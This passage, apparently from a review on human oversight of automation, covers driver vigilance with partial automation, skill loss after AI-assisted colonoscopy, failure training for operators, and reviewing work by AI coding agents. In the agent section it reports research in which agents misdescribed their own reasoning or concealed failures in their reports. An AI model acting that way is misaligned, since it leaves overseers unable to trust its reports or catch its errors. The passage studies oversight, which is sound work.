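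For the gaze result, Vasta and Biondi counted looking at the dashboard as looking away, although a driver supervising the automation has a good reason to look there, for example to check that it is still on. However, glances at the road and mirrors also fell (−0.62), so extra dashboard checks can't be the whole explanation. The average also does not show how long drivers looked away at a time, which matters a great deal for safety. Guidelines from the US road safety regulator treat a task as distracting if it takes single glances of more than two seconds and more than 12 seconds in total.

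The evidence on other activities, such as using a phone, is weaker. The overall effect comes mostly from three simulator samples, and Vasta and Biondi found signs that small studies with large effects were more likely to be published. They found no reliable difference on real roads. Drivers' inexperience may partly explain this, because in one road study they describe, only drivers already familiar with partial automation did more unrelated things while using it. In another, which recorded 19 drivers for up to a year, drivers were more likely to browse on their phones with the automation on, but their unrelated activities did not increase overall.

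Neither meta-analysis compared crash rates, so neither can show whether the cars were safer overall. Partial automation is mainly a convenience, and buyers should not assume it prevents crashes the way automatic emergency braking does.

#### Drivers who hit an obstacle they were looking at

A driver who keeps looking at the road may still fail to act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) describes three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. After 30 minutes of highly reliable automation, the car in front moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag that the driver had to avoid. Reminders to supervise kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. But 21 of 76 drivers (28 percent) crashed while looking at the obstacle, despite explicit instructions about the system's limits.

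With 76 drivers, the true crash rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 39 percent. The figure also combines two obstacles, one of them a garbage bag that a driver might reasonably decide not to swerve for. A crash rate with automation also does not show how many of the same drivers would have crashed without it. Still, these drivers had seen the obstacle, so inattention in the ordinary sense cannot explain the crashes. The researchers' explanation is that the drivers expected the car to deal with the obstacle and did not understand that they had to act.

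*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, did compare automated with manual driving, and its results fit this explanation. Drivers using automation began their first relevant manoeuvre later and came closer in time to a collision. Under manual control, most drivers acted before the hazard became urgent. But there was only one significant difference in when drivers first looked at a hazard, and the researchers suspected it was due to chance.

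This limits the use of eye-tracking cameras and steering wheel sensors. They can detect a driver who has stopped watching, which is useful given the gaze results, but not one who is watching and waiting for the car to brake. To identify that driver, an assessor has to stage an event that the automation will not handle, on a track or in a simulator, and measure when the driver acts.

### Colonoscopy after routine AI use

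In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the video as the doctor watches. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which looked at several medical centres that had introduced such software. The study measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. In procedures done without AI, this rate fell by about a fifth, from 28.4 percent before the software was introduced to 22.4 percent afterwards.

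This result measures unaided performance, not vigilance, because the doctors had no AI to supervise in these procedures and no wrong advice to resist. The nearest laboratory equivalent is return-to-manual performance, but the doctors had used the automation in real work, while most laboratory participants use it for only a few hours. The comparison does not show whether doctors watch the video less carefully while the AI is running, or how many extra adenomas they find with its help. A hospital would need to know both to decide whether the AI was worth having.

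The study was also observational, so the AI may not have caused the decline. The detection rate depends on how many patients have adenomas and on the doctor's skill. If doctors began to reserve the AI for higher-risk patients, for example, the remaining patients would have fewer adenomas, and the rate would fall without any loss of skill. Gan and Gan mention changes in effort and in the mix of cases as possible explanations. A stronger study would test doctors on recorded procedures with known adenomas, before their hospital introduced the AI and at intervals afterwards, and compare them with doctors at hospitals without it.

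Gan and Gan also offer a theory of how such a loss could happen without anyone being careless. Their mathematical model describes an organisation that has an automated checker and can pay to keep its staff in practice. The better the checker, the less extra human skill adds while the checker works, so the organisation saves money by training people less. In their example, an organisation with a poor checker detects 86.8 percent of errors while the checker works, and one with an excellent checker detects 99.3 percent. When the checker fails, the first still detects 75 percent and the second only 21.5 percent.

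These numbers follow from the model's assumptions, not from measurements of a real organisation. They show that a better tool can leave people less prepared for its failure, but not how often this happens. As a stopgap, staff could report anything remotely suspicious. In the model, this raises the false alarm rate from 5 to 20 percent and lets the second organisation detect 50.6 percent of errors on the first day. Sensitivity (d′), by the usual formula, is about 0.86 in both cases, so staff are more willing to report suspected errors but no better at recognising them. This might be acceptable for a day or two, but someone would have to investigate four times as many false alarms.

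### How supervising an AI agent differs from flying with an autopilot

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task in many steps with little human direction. A coding agent can plan a software change, edit the files, run tests and report that it has finished. The person who asked for the change then has to decide whether to accept it.

A pilot who doubts the autopilot can check the airspeed indicator, which works whether or not the autopilot does. The supervisor of an AI agent may have no equivalent instrument. Most of the readily available information comes from the agent itself, including its summary of the work, its stated reasoning and the tests it wrote. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents misdescribed their own reasoning or concealed failures in their reports. A supervisor who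 wants independent evidence often has to produce it by reading the code or writing a new test.

People also often review an agent's work only after it has acted, when it may already have edited dozens of files. For software this can be an advantage, because a proposed change can usually wait and the reviewer has far more time than a pilot close to a stall. But a later review can't undo an action such as publishing private data. Some agents therefore ask for permission as they work. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who face a constant stream of requests stop paying attention to what they are approving.

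Finally, an agent's errors are much more varied. The students in the spacecraft experiment knew there were nine possible faults and knew which readings would confirm each. A program can be wrong in countless ways, so no fixed list of checks will cover them all. This also makes supervisors harder to test, because someone who catches one planted error may easily miss the next.

Mitchell and colleagues go further and claim that using agents erodes the skills people need to oversee them. Their position paper draws on other people's research and reports no experiment, so this claim still needs testing.

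### Thirty-six programmers and the defects they missed

The most direct evidence on supervising agents comes from *Looks Fine to Me*, an October 2026 experiment by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python programming skills each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it had an obvious defect, which made the automatic checks fail and came with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which the checks did not detect. Participants had been told that the checks covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, edit it, run their own tests or question the agent.

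Participants fixed 28 (39 percent) of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers traced how far each attempt got.

| How far the participant got | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
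| Tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

One task shows why general checks were not enough. The agent had to write code that added up a customer's charges and subtracted any refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal the error. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see it at once, because the balance should have been zero.

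In 29 of the 43 failures, participants never tried a check aimed at a particular requirement. Most of them still ran optional checks, since 65 of the 71 attempts included at least one check beyond the compulsory ones. As in the spacecraft experiment, an auditor who judged people by how many checks they ran would have passed many who missed the error.

Gaze and heart rate did not reliably distinguish the defects people fixed from those they missed. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, but they must have spent some of the extra time on the repair itself. Beginners fixed 17 percent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent. Experience with AI agents made no reliable difference to how many defects people fixed.

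#### Whether a visible failure makes people more careful

After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. In the last three, they fixed 51 percent of silent defects, up from 28 percent. They checked about as often as before, but more of their checks were relevant and they understood the results better. Everyone received the feedback, so the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of practice.

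Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure makes people more careful for a short time and that a single success can undo the effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

This is a weak basis for a rule about reminders, because the second group had only six people. Participants also fixed 39 percent of silent defects that came before the obvious one in the same round, so the 50 percent afterwards is only a small improvement. The 1 in 11 result is more striking, but it may be wrong because the published figures are slightly inconsistent. The two groups fixed 13 of 35 defects in total, while the paper reports 40 percent for silent defects after an obvious one, which would be 14. If the missing success belongs to the group of six, that group's rate would be 2 in 11.

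#### How far the results apply to real work

The experiment had no group that programmed without an agent, so it cannot show what the agent improved or how many similar mistakes people would have made in their own code. The success rate also varied by defect, from 8 percent for one task to 75 percent for another, so the average of 39 percent is specific to the six defects the researchers chose.

Real supervisors could do better or worse than the participants did. The agent's code was defective in four of the six tasks, which gave participants far more reason for suspicion than a good agent would. But nothing serious depended on the result, and one participant admitted to checking less for that reason. The finding most likely to apply outside the study is that people can check the work, feel confident and still not have tested what matters.

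### A company that doubled its output of code

Experiments last an hour or two, but *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their output within a year, as measured by the number of pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before the company adopts ("merges") it.

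The average active developer's output more than doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of this increase may not be due to AI, since other things changed over the same period. The researchers' main estimate, which compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is that AI use raised output by a factor of about 1.5. They regard the company as an unusually favourable case because it did not limit spending on AI tools.

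The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Approvals without any comment stayed at about half.

People reviewed more pull requests than before, but the total number had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level. By these percentages, for every 100 pull requests at the start, people reviewed about 89 and commented on about 39. By the end, there were 310 for every original 100, and people reviewed about 211 and commented on about 65. The number that nobody reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. The number of reviewers grew by only half, so the load on each one doubled. This looks more like a shortage of reviewing time than complacency, and telling people to be more careful would not have solved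 it.

Reviewers also did not seem to be more lenient with AI-written code. Among pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review, and they received about 9 percent more comments. Review declined for all the code, and by the end the company attributed most of that code to AI.

#### Why flat reverts do not show careful review

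When a merged change causes trouble, developers can revert it, restoring the earlier code. The share of pull requests that were reverts did not rise at this company. The share that the company merged fell from 91 to 85 percent, which He and colleagues call essentially flat. They reasonably treat these figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but the figures are not evidence that reviewers stayed careful.

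The revert rate depends on both how good the code was before review and how well people reviewed it. Suppose 4 in every 100 changes are faulty and reviewers catch half of them, so developers later revert the other 2. If the AI tools then improve so that only 2 in 100 changes are faulty, but reviewers catch neither, the revert rate is still 2 in 100.

A revert also requires someone to notice the fault and trace it to a particular change. Confusing or hard-to-maintain code may never be reverted, and He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss such problems. Developers may repair a fault instead of restoring the old code. Bug fixes per developer rose by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for all pull requests. The researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones, though developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix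 than with a new feature.

The merge rate is even less informative, because it rises when reviewers approve changes without reading them. To find out whether review is still careful, the company would have to plant known defects in some pull requests and count how many the reviewers catch before the code is merged.

### Mixed evidence from other software projects

Studies of other projects differ on how much human review AI-written code receives, partly because they use different counting methods. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, mostly AI developers. People reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for those with signs of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. However, the gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people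 accounted for it.

The same study found much less review for a group it calls fleet operators. People reviewed fewer than 30 percent of this group's pull requests, or about 40 percent counting only projects that were active throughout. The rate had been only about 50 percent in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so AI can account for only part of the difference. Human comments per thousand lines of code also fell, which may mean reviewers were paying less attention.

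*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests written by a person together with an AI closed without an explicit review. By contrast, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that in the typical project, the share of pull requests merged without review was close to zero every month, for both agents and people. The second study calculated a rate for each project first so that a few very large projects could not dominate the result, which may explain some of the disagreement.

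Projects seemed to choose which of the agents' changes to merge without review. They merged 69 percent of changes to tests this way, but only 25 percent of bug fixes. If a mistake in a test does less harm than a mistake in a bug fix, this is a sensible way to use limited time. It becomes risky if developers then rely on the unreviewed tests to check the agent's other work, because tests are often the closest thing a reviewer has to an independent check.

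Merge speed and comment counts are also hard to interpret. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merged agents' pull requests faster on average than people's, which could mean that reviewers were less careful or that agents got easier tasks. But pull requests from four of the five agents studied drew more comments than people's did. The paper takes this as a sign that reviewers were more engaged, but it could also mean that they found more to correct.

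## Training operators with deliberate automation failures

In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed more hidden defects after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed, although practice could also explain the improvement. Failure training is meant to produce the same effect. The instructor deliberately makes the automation miss a fault or give a wrong answer, and the trainee has to notice and deal with it.

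The training is meant to change what operators expect. In the experiments described here, the trainees had already learned to do the task by hand, so they knew how to check the automation, but they might have lacked a reason to keep checking a machine that had always been right.

Manzey and colleagues describe how operators could lose the habit of checking. Each correct output raises the operator's trust, and the operator checks a little less. Because the output is right anyway, the operator learns that skipping the check saves effort and does no harm. The more reliable the automation, the longer this can go on. A failure has the opposite effect, and they expected one failure to have a much larger effect than one success.

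Longer practice with a faultless aid may not help operators monitor it, because it only lengthens the run of successes. Operators may be warned that the automation can fail, but during such practice they see it succeed every time. Failure training lets them see for themselves that it can fail.

### Practising missed alarms

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this with 24 engineering students, excluding one who didn't follow the instructions. The students supervised the simulated life-support system described earlier. Their aid raised an alarm, gave a diagnosis and listed the actions to take, which the students carried out themselves. They spent a four-hour session learning to diagnose and manage faults by hand. On another day, they practised with the aid and then took a 100-minute test.

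All the students were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During practice, each student encountered ten faults. The aid detected and correctly diagnosed all ten for half the students, but missed two for the others.

If the automation deliberately misses a fault and the trainee doesn't notice, the trainee learns nothing, because nothing seems to have gone wrong. Bahner and colleagues therefore asked the students to write down every fault they noticed, and gave them feedback on how well they had detected faults after each of the three 20-minute practice periods. Training that included the misses but not the feedback might be less effective.

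The test contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled the next two correctly, missed the thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

Bahner and colleagues measured two kinds of checking over the first nine faults. To see whether students relied on the alarm, they counted the readings each student opened in the two minutes before a fault, while the aid reported nothing wrong. To see whether students relied on the diagnosis, they identified the readings relevant to verifying it and calculated what share each student opened before ordering a repair. When the aid missed a fault, a student made an omission error by not acknowledging the fault before a value such as oxygen went beyond the outer limit of its range.

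| Outcome | Warning only | Warning and practised misses |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute when no fault was reported | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Relevant readings opened to verify a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

(The last two rows give the average for all students, since the groups did not differ reliably.)

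The reduction in omission errors at the first missed alarm is large. The percentages fit 8 of 10 students in one group and 2 of 11 in the other. If the training had no effect, the chance of a difference at least this large would be less than 1 in 100 by an exact test. The increase in checking is less certain because it only just reached statistical significance.

It is also unclear whether the trained students did better because they checked more. Students who caught the first missed alarm had not checked reliably more than those who overlooked it. The trained students had already had two chances to spot a fault without an alarm, so they may have become better at recognising faults as well as more inclined to look for them. An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving a third group the same two faults during manual practice, with no aid to detect them.

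The difference between the groups disappeared at the second missed alarm because the untrained students had improved. One failure during the test seems to have had the same effect on them as the training had on the others. Failure training therefore helps by letting operators experience their first failure where it can do no harm. This is valuable when failures are years apart, but less so when a system fails every week, since operators will soon see it fail anyway.

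The second miss came only three faults after the first, or about 20 minutes later if the faults were evenly spaced. This shows that people respond quickly to a failure, but not how long they remember it.

### Practising one kind of failure does not prepare people for another

Practice with missed alarms did not make students check diagnoses more carefully. Both groups opened about the same share of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, before the automation had failed in the test. This is the experiment's best evidence that the effect of training is specific to the failure practised.

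By the time the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, the untrained students had also seen it miss two faults in roughly the previous half-hour. This makes the result harder to interpret, because the comparison was no longer between people who had experienced a failure and people who had not. It also makes it more surprising that about 17 of the 23 students accepted the wrong diagnosis.

The experiment was also too small to show that the training made no difference to this error. If 8 of 11 students in one group followed the wrong diagnosis and 9 of 12 in the other, the true difference could be up to about 35 percentage points in either direction.

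An earlier experiment tested the opposite case. As Bahner and colleagues describe it, Manzey, Bahner and Hueper (2006) gave one group wrong diagnoses during training and told the other group only that failures might occur. In the test, the first group checked diagnoses more thoroughly. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers found that this group did not check more while the aid was reporting no fault.

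In a further article on this kind of training, Bahner, Hueper and Manzey (2008) report that 21 percent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. That would be five of the 24 participants, too few to establish whether training reduced the error. With groups of 12, the difference would have been significant only if all five had been in the untrained group. The stronger finding is that training increased checking.

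Together, these experiments suggest that people judge the functions of a single device separately. Researchers studying simple warning systems similarly distinguish reliance (taking no precautions while the system is silent) from compliance (acting when it gives a warning). A missed alarm gives people a reason to stop trusting silence, but no obvious reason to doubt a diagnosis. A trainee might even conclude that the aid's only weakness is missing faults, and that whatever it reports must be right.

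Bahner and colleagues cite conflicting work by Muir and Moray, in which distrust of one function spread to others. They regard their own result as partly good news, since an operator who loses confidence in the alarm can still use reliable diagnoses.

Whether operators should keep trusting the diagnosis depends on why the alarm failed. An alarm threshold that was set too high may not affect the diagnosis, but if a sensor was sending false data to both functions, the missed alarm is a reason to doubt the diagnosis too. An instructor who knows which functions share sensors or software can explain this when reviewing a planted failure. None of these experiments tested whether such an explanation would help people apply what they learned from one failure to another.

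Bahner and colleagues recommend that training cover every automated function and the ways it can fail. Their data also suggest testing for each kind of error separately, because students who made one kind were no more likely to make the other. The experiment had 23 students, so it could have missed a moderate association, but an assessor has no basis for assuming that someone who notices missing alarms will also reject wrong advice.

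### The effect of one early failure

A larger experiment tested how failures and correct outputs change people's behaviour over time. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey first reported it in *Misuse of automation* (2010), and it later became the second experiment in the article by Manzey and colleagues.

Eighty-eight engineering students used the most automated version of the life-support aid, which carried out the whole repair once they confirmed its diagnosis. Before using it, they practised by hand and passed a test. The aid was always right in a short practice trial, but the experimenters told the students that it was not perfectly reliable and that they should always cross-check its diagnosis before confirming it.

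The aid misdiagnosed the first fault of the session for half the students. Anyone who followed the wrong diagnosis would have found out, because the alarm stays red after a wrong repair. The aid then gave either 5 correct diagnoses in a half-hour session or 20 in a two-hour session. The other half of the students received the same number of correct diagnoses without an earlier failure. All four groups of 22 then received a wrong diagnosis. The experimenters had told everyone to expect five half-hour blocks so that nobody could guess when the session would end.

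| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, no earlier failure | Followed it, one earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 (27%) | 0 of 22 (0%) |
| 20 | 3 of 22 (14%) | 2 of 22 (9%) |
| Both | 9 of 44 (20%) | 2 of 44 (5%) |

Seeing one earlier failure reduced the share of students who followed the final wrong diagnosis from about 20 to 5 percent. At that rate, an instructor would have to show about six people a failure to prevent one of them from accepting the next wrong diagnosis. The probability of a difference this large arising by chance is below 3 percent by the reported test, but about 5 percent by an exact test, which suits such small counts better. One more error in the group that had seen a failure would have raised the exact test's result to about 12 percent.

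#### Trust recovered, but checking did not fall

Students in the two-hour groups rated their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale before each block and at the end. Trust rose over the first three blocks in the group that saw no early failure, then fell sharply after the final wrong diagnosis. In the group that saw an early failure, trust fell immediately and was still low after five correct diagnoses. It recovered slowly over the next ten but never reached the other group's level. The second failure lowered it again, but by less than the first.

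Over the two hours, students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4 percent of the readings needed to verify correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0 percent for the others, so they skipped about a third as many necessary checks. The difference did not shrink reliably from block to block, even as trust recovered. An employer who used trust ratings to decide when operators needed more training could therefore retrain people who were still checking well.

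The students who had seen a failure also took no longer, on average, to accept or reject a diagnosis, so they seem to have checked more without slowing down noticeably. The result could be less favourable with an aid whose readings take minutes to find, because each extra check would take longer.

The experiment supports the claim that a failure makes people more careful, but it offers little evidence that a run of correct outputs makes them less careful. Students without an early failure came to trust the aid more, but neither group's checking declined reliably. They also made fewer errors after 20 correct diagnoses than after 5, the opposite of what Manzey and colleagues had expected, although the difference could easily be due to chance.

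#### How long the benefit lasted

Manzey and colleagues conclude that a failure affects behaviour for longer than it affects trust. Their data support this for checking over a period of two hours, but not for errors. After 5 correct diagnoses, one group made six errors and the other made none, and an exact test gives about a 2 percent probability of a difference that large by chance. After 20 correct diagnoses, the counts were three and two.

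The smaller difference does not prove that the benefit wore off. Most of the change came from the students without an early failure, who made three fewer errors in the longer session, and groups of 22 are too small to measure such changes. But the experiment provides almost no evidence that one deliberate failure will prevent errors even two hours later, let alone after six months of normal work.

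The early failure also happened in the same session as the final one. In ordinary training, the failure happens in a classroom or simulator, and operators may decide that the training version of the automation is less reliable than the one at work. The experiment by Bahner and colleagues is a little closer to ordinary training because its planted failures occurred in a separate practice period, though on the same day as the test.

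#### Errors that more checking would not prevent

Only 6 of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis had skipped a necessary reading. Of the other five, three said the nitrogen flow they had looked at was normal, when it was much lower. The wrong diagnosis implied a normal flow, so they may have remembered what they expected to see. A fourth could not recall how two critical readings compared. The fifth reported the contradictory readings correctly but had followed the diagnosis anyway, and could not clearly explain why.

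By contrast, only 4 of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis could not recall every reading they had checked. Remembering the readings may not be why they caught the error, since noticing a contradiction would also make the readings easier to remember.

Training that just increases the number of checks might therefore prevent only about half of these errors. An instructor could also ask trainees to say what a reading should be if the diagnosis is right, then look and say what it is. A trainee who expects a normal flow and has to state the actual figure may find it harder to overlook the difference. This exercise is reasonable to try, but these experiments did not test it.

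### Warnings and longer practice

Warning operators takes much less work than planting failures, but the evidence suggests that a warning is not enough. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, four in five students who had received only a warning did not notice the first time the system failed to raise an alarm. However, every group in these experiments received a warning, so we can't tell how much worse people would have done without one. The results therefore support using planted failures in addition to a warning, but they don't justify dropping the warning.

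Longer practice is another alternative. Singh, Tiwari and Singh gave 120 nonpilots ten minutes of manual practice, then either 30 or 60 minutes of training with an automated flight task. The automation had low, moderate or high reliability, and participants had to detect its malfunctions while steering and managing fuel. In their summary, Singh and colleagues report that constant high reliability increased complacency, but they mention no benefit from the extra 30 minutes of training.

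That is weak evidence that the length of practice made no difference. The comparison also doesn't test longer practice against planted failures, because people who practised with unreliable automation encountered failures during training. An extra half-hour probably exposed them to more failures, whereas people with highly reliable automation mostly saw it work correctly. Anyone repeating the experiment should vary the length of practice and the number of failures separately.

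The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more definite, concluding that simple practice cannot overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, in beginners or in experts. Manzey co-wrote the review, but his own experiments, including the later one with 88 students, gave more hopeful results.

The two positions are compatible if "prevent" means eliminating the error. Two of the 11 students who had practised with missed alarms still overlooked the first one in the test, and the true rate after such training could plausibly be from about 2 to 52 percent. The 44 students who had already seen a wrong diagnosis made 2 errors, which is consistent with a true rate of about 1 to 15 percent. An employer should therefore expect some errors after either kind of training, and needs to know what will happen when a trained operator makes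 one.

The phrase "reduces but does not eliminate" fairly describes the effect of training on the kinds of failure people have practised. It would be misleading for automation failures in general, because neither experiment found that people became better at handling kinds they had not practised. The evidence is strongest for omission errors at the first missed alarm. It is weaker for commission errors, where it depends on a few errors in one experiment. The experiments also did not measure whether failure training preserves return-to-manual performance. Planted failures make people do some of the work themselves, but two missed alarms give them very little practice.

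The percentages do not transfer from one workplace to another. Even across versions of the same simulation, the share of students who followed the first wrong diagnosis they encountered ranged from about 20 to 74 percent. To know how many errors remain after training, an employer has to measure them.

### Planning the training

The first step is to list each of the automation's functions and how it can fail. Incident reports and the designers' fault analysis are good places to start. For an aid like the one in the spacecraft, the list might look like this.

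| Planted failure | Correct response | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| A fault develops without an alarm | Notice the change and start a diagnosis | Time from the start of the fault |
| The diagnosis is wrong | Reject it before ordering a repair | Whether the operator follows it, and which readings he or she opened |
| The diagnosis is right but the recommended action is wrong | Choose another action | Whether the operator carries out the wrong action |
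| An alarm sounds when nothing is wrong | Confirm that the process is normal and leave it alone | Unnecessary interventions |
| The machine reports an action that it did not carry out | Notice that the process has not responded | Time until the operator takes over |
| The aid stops working | Do the task by hand | Speed and accuracy compared with earlier manual work |

The failure-training experiments by Manzey's group cover only the first two rows. Including the other rows is a judgement based on how specific the effects of training seem to be.

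Few employers will have time to practise everything on the list. Because practice with one function seems to help little with another, it is probably better to plant one failure in each important function than several in the same one. Within a function, the instructor can start with failures that are both likely and harmful. The primary instruments must show enough for the operator to detect the failure. A failure that nobody could have noticed teaches operators only that checking is useless, and it needs a technical remedy instead.

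The experiments give little guidance on how many failures to plant. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, the aid missed two of ten faults during practice, a far higher failure rate than most employers would accept. In the experiment with 88 students, a single failure was enough to change their checking. Starting with one or two failures for each function seems reasonable, because operators who see many more may learn to distrust highly reliable automation.

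After each failure, the instructor should show the trainee which readings contradicted the automation and when they first did so. This matters most for trainees who missed the failure.

### Testing whether the training worked

The assessor should hold back at least one kind of failure from the training and use it in the test. If operators have practised with wrong diagnoses of leaking valves, for example, the assessor can plant a wrong diagnosis of a broken sensor, which is a new example of a familiar kind of failure, and a correct diagnosis with a wrong recommended action, which is a different kind. If operators catch only the first, they have learned something useful but need practice with more kinds of failure. If they miss both, the original training probably did not work. After the test, they should practise the held-back kind of failure so that nobody returns to work unprepared for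 it.

The order of failures in a test also matters, because each failure trains the operator. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, untrained students had caught up with the trained ones by the second missed alarm. An assessor who plants several failures and averages the results could therefore conclude that the training was useless. Assessors should score the first failure separately and vary which kind of failure operators meet first.

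The test should come after a realistic delay. An employer could randomly assign some operators to be tested after one month and others after six. Testing the same people both times would be easier to arrange, but the first test would refresh their training before the second.

The test also needs a comparison group of untrained operators, because people may improve for other reasons. The employer can train half the operators now and the rest after the test. If the test measures whether people follow a wrong diagnosis, only a large organisation will have enough operators. It would need about 75 people in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting a drop from 20 to 5 percent in the share who do so. Measuring the share of necessary readings that people open requires fewer, since it revealed a difference with only 22 in each group, but it will not identify people who look at the readings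 without taking them in.

An employer with a small control room cannot measure precisely how often its operators still miss failures. If all 12 operators catch a planted failure, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 22 percent. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 5 percent, an assessor would need to test at least 59 operators and find that all of them caught the failure. A small employer could combine its results with those of other sites that use the same system and training.

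#### The cost of extra suspicion

Training might also make operators reject correct advice, slow down or neglect other duties. Bahner and colleagues found that trained students opened almost five more readings a minute while nothing was wrong, but did not report whether the extra checking affected the side tasks. Employers should measure how well operators perform their other duties before and after training.

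A small increase in how often operators reject correct advice can cancel the benefit of training. Suppose an aid gives 1,000 diagnoses, 950 of them correct, and training reduces the share of wrong diagnoses that operators follow from 20 to 5 percent. Operators will then follow seven or eight fewer of the 50 wrong diagnoses. If they also become 0.8 percentage points more likely to reject a correct diagnosis, they will reject seven or eight more correct ones. With an aid that is right 99 percent of the time, an increase of about 0.15 percentage points would be enough to cancel the benefit.

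Rejecting a correct diagnosis might add a few minutes of checking, while following a wrong one could damage the plant. But the employer must count both errors to tell whether operators have become better at distinguishing right from wrong advice or are just rejecting more of it. The test should therefore include correct diagnoses, some of them unusual enough that a suspicious operator might doubt them.

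### Drivers and supervisors of AI agents

The failure-training experiments described here all used students and a simulated spacecraft, so applying their results to cars or software requires some caution.

For drivers of partly automated cars, the most relevant failure is the car not reacting to an obstacle. In the test-track experiments described earlier, some drivers crashed while looking straight at the obstacle, even though they had received explicit instructions about the system's limits. Drivers who have already experienced the car failing to brake, in a simulator or with a soft target on a track, might be quicker to act. An experimenter could check this by giving one group that experience and another only the instructions, then testing both with a different obstacle on another day.

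AI agents pose a harder problem because their errors are more varied. The programmers who improved after feedback had seen different defects in the earlier tasks, so what they learned may have carried over to new kinds of defects. The improvement may instead have come from practice.

An instructor cannot plant every mistake that a coding agent might make, so programmers may benefit more from practising a method of checking, such as choosing an input for each requirement that would reveal whether the code meets it. The instructor can then test them on a kind of requirement that did not appear in training. If they catch only defects like the ones they practised on, the training will offer little protection against new kinds of mistake.

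### Whether training helps equally at every degree of automation

These experiments do not show whether failure training makes a more automated system safe enough to choose over a less automated one. Participants in the experiment with 88 students used only an aid that carried out repairs itself, while those in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues used only an aid that left repairs to the operator. Comparing the two experiments would not help, because the failures used in training were different.

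In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students with the most automated aid tended to skip the difficult checks that required them to operate the controls. Training that restored those checks could help them more than it helps students who already made the checks. But a planted wrong diagnosis might not improve the manual control skills that the most automated aid seemed to weaken.

An experiment could settle this by testing two degrees of automation, each with and without failure training. Suppose 20 percent of people follow a wrong diagnosis at either degree without training, and training reduces this to 5 percent at one degree but has no effect at the other. The experiment would need about 185 people in each of the four groups, or 740 in all, for an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference in training's effect.

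## Choosing a degree of automation and its safeguards

A buyer usually has to choose a degree of automation before experiments have settled the question, so the choice rests on estimates of how much the extra automation helps, how often it will fail, and how much worse people will handle the failures. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed combining such estimates into an expected value for each option, which is the sum of every possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. To decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures, the buyer needs to know how often each misses a failure or raises a false alarm, what right and wrong decisions are worth, and how often failures occur. The same method can compare two kinds of automation.

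### Weighing the gain against the failures

If two systems fail equally often and raise equally many false alarms, the comparison reduces to a short rule. Let g be the gain per task from the extra automation, p the share of tasks on which the automation fails, Δm the rise in the operator's chance of missing a failure, and L the loss from each miss. The extra automation pays if

g > p × Δm × L

The right-hand side is the expected extra loss per task. (Strictly, the gain arises only when the automation works, but this hardly matters if failures are rare.) Dividing g by Δm × L gives the break-even failure rate, above which the less automated system is better.

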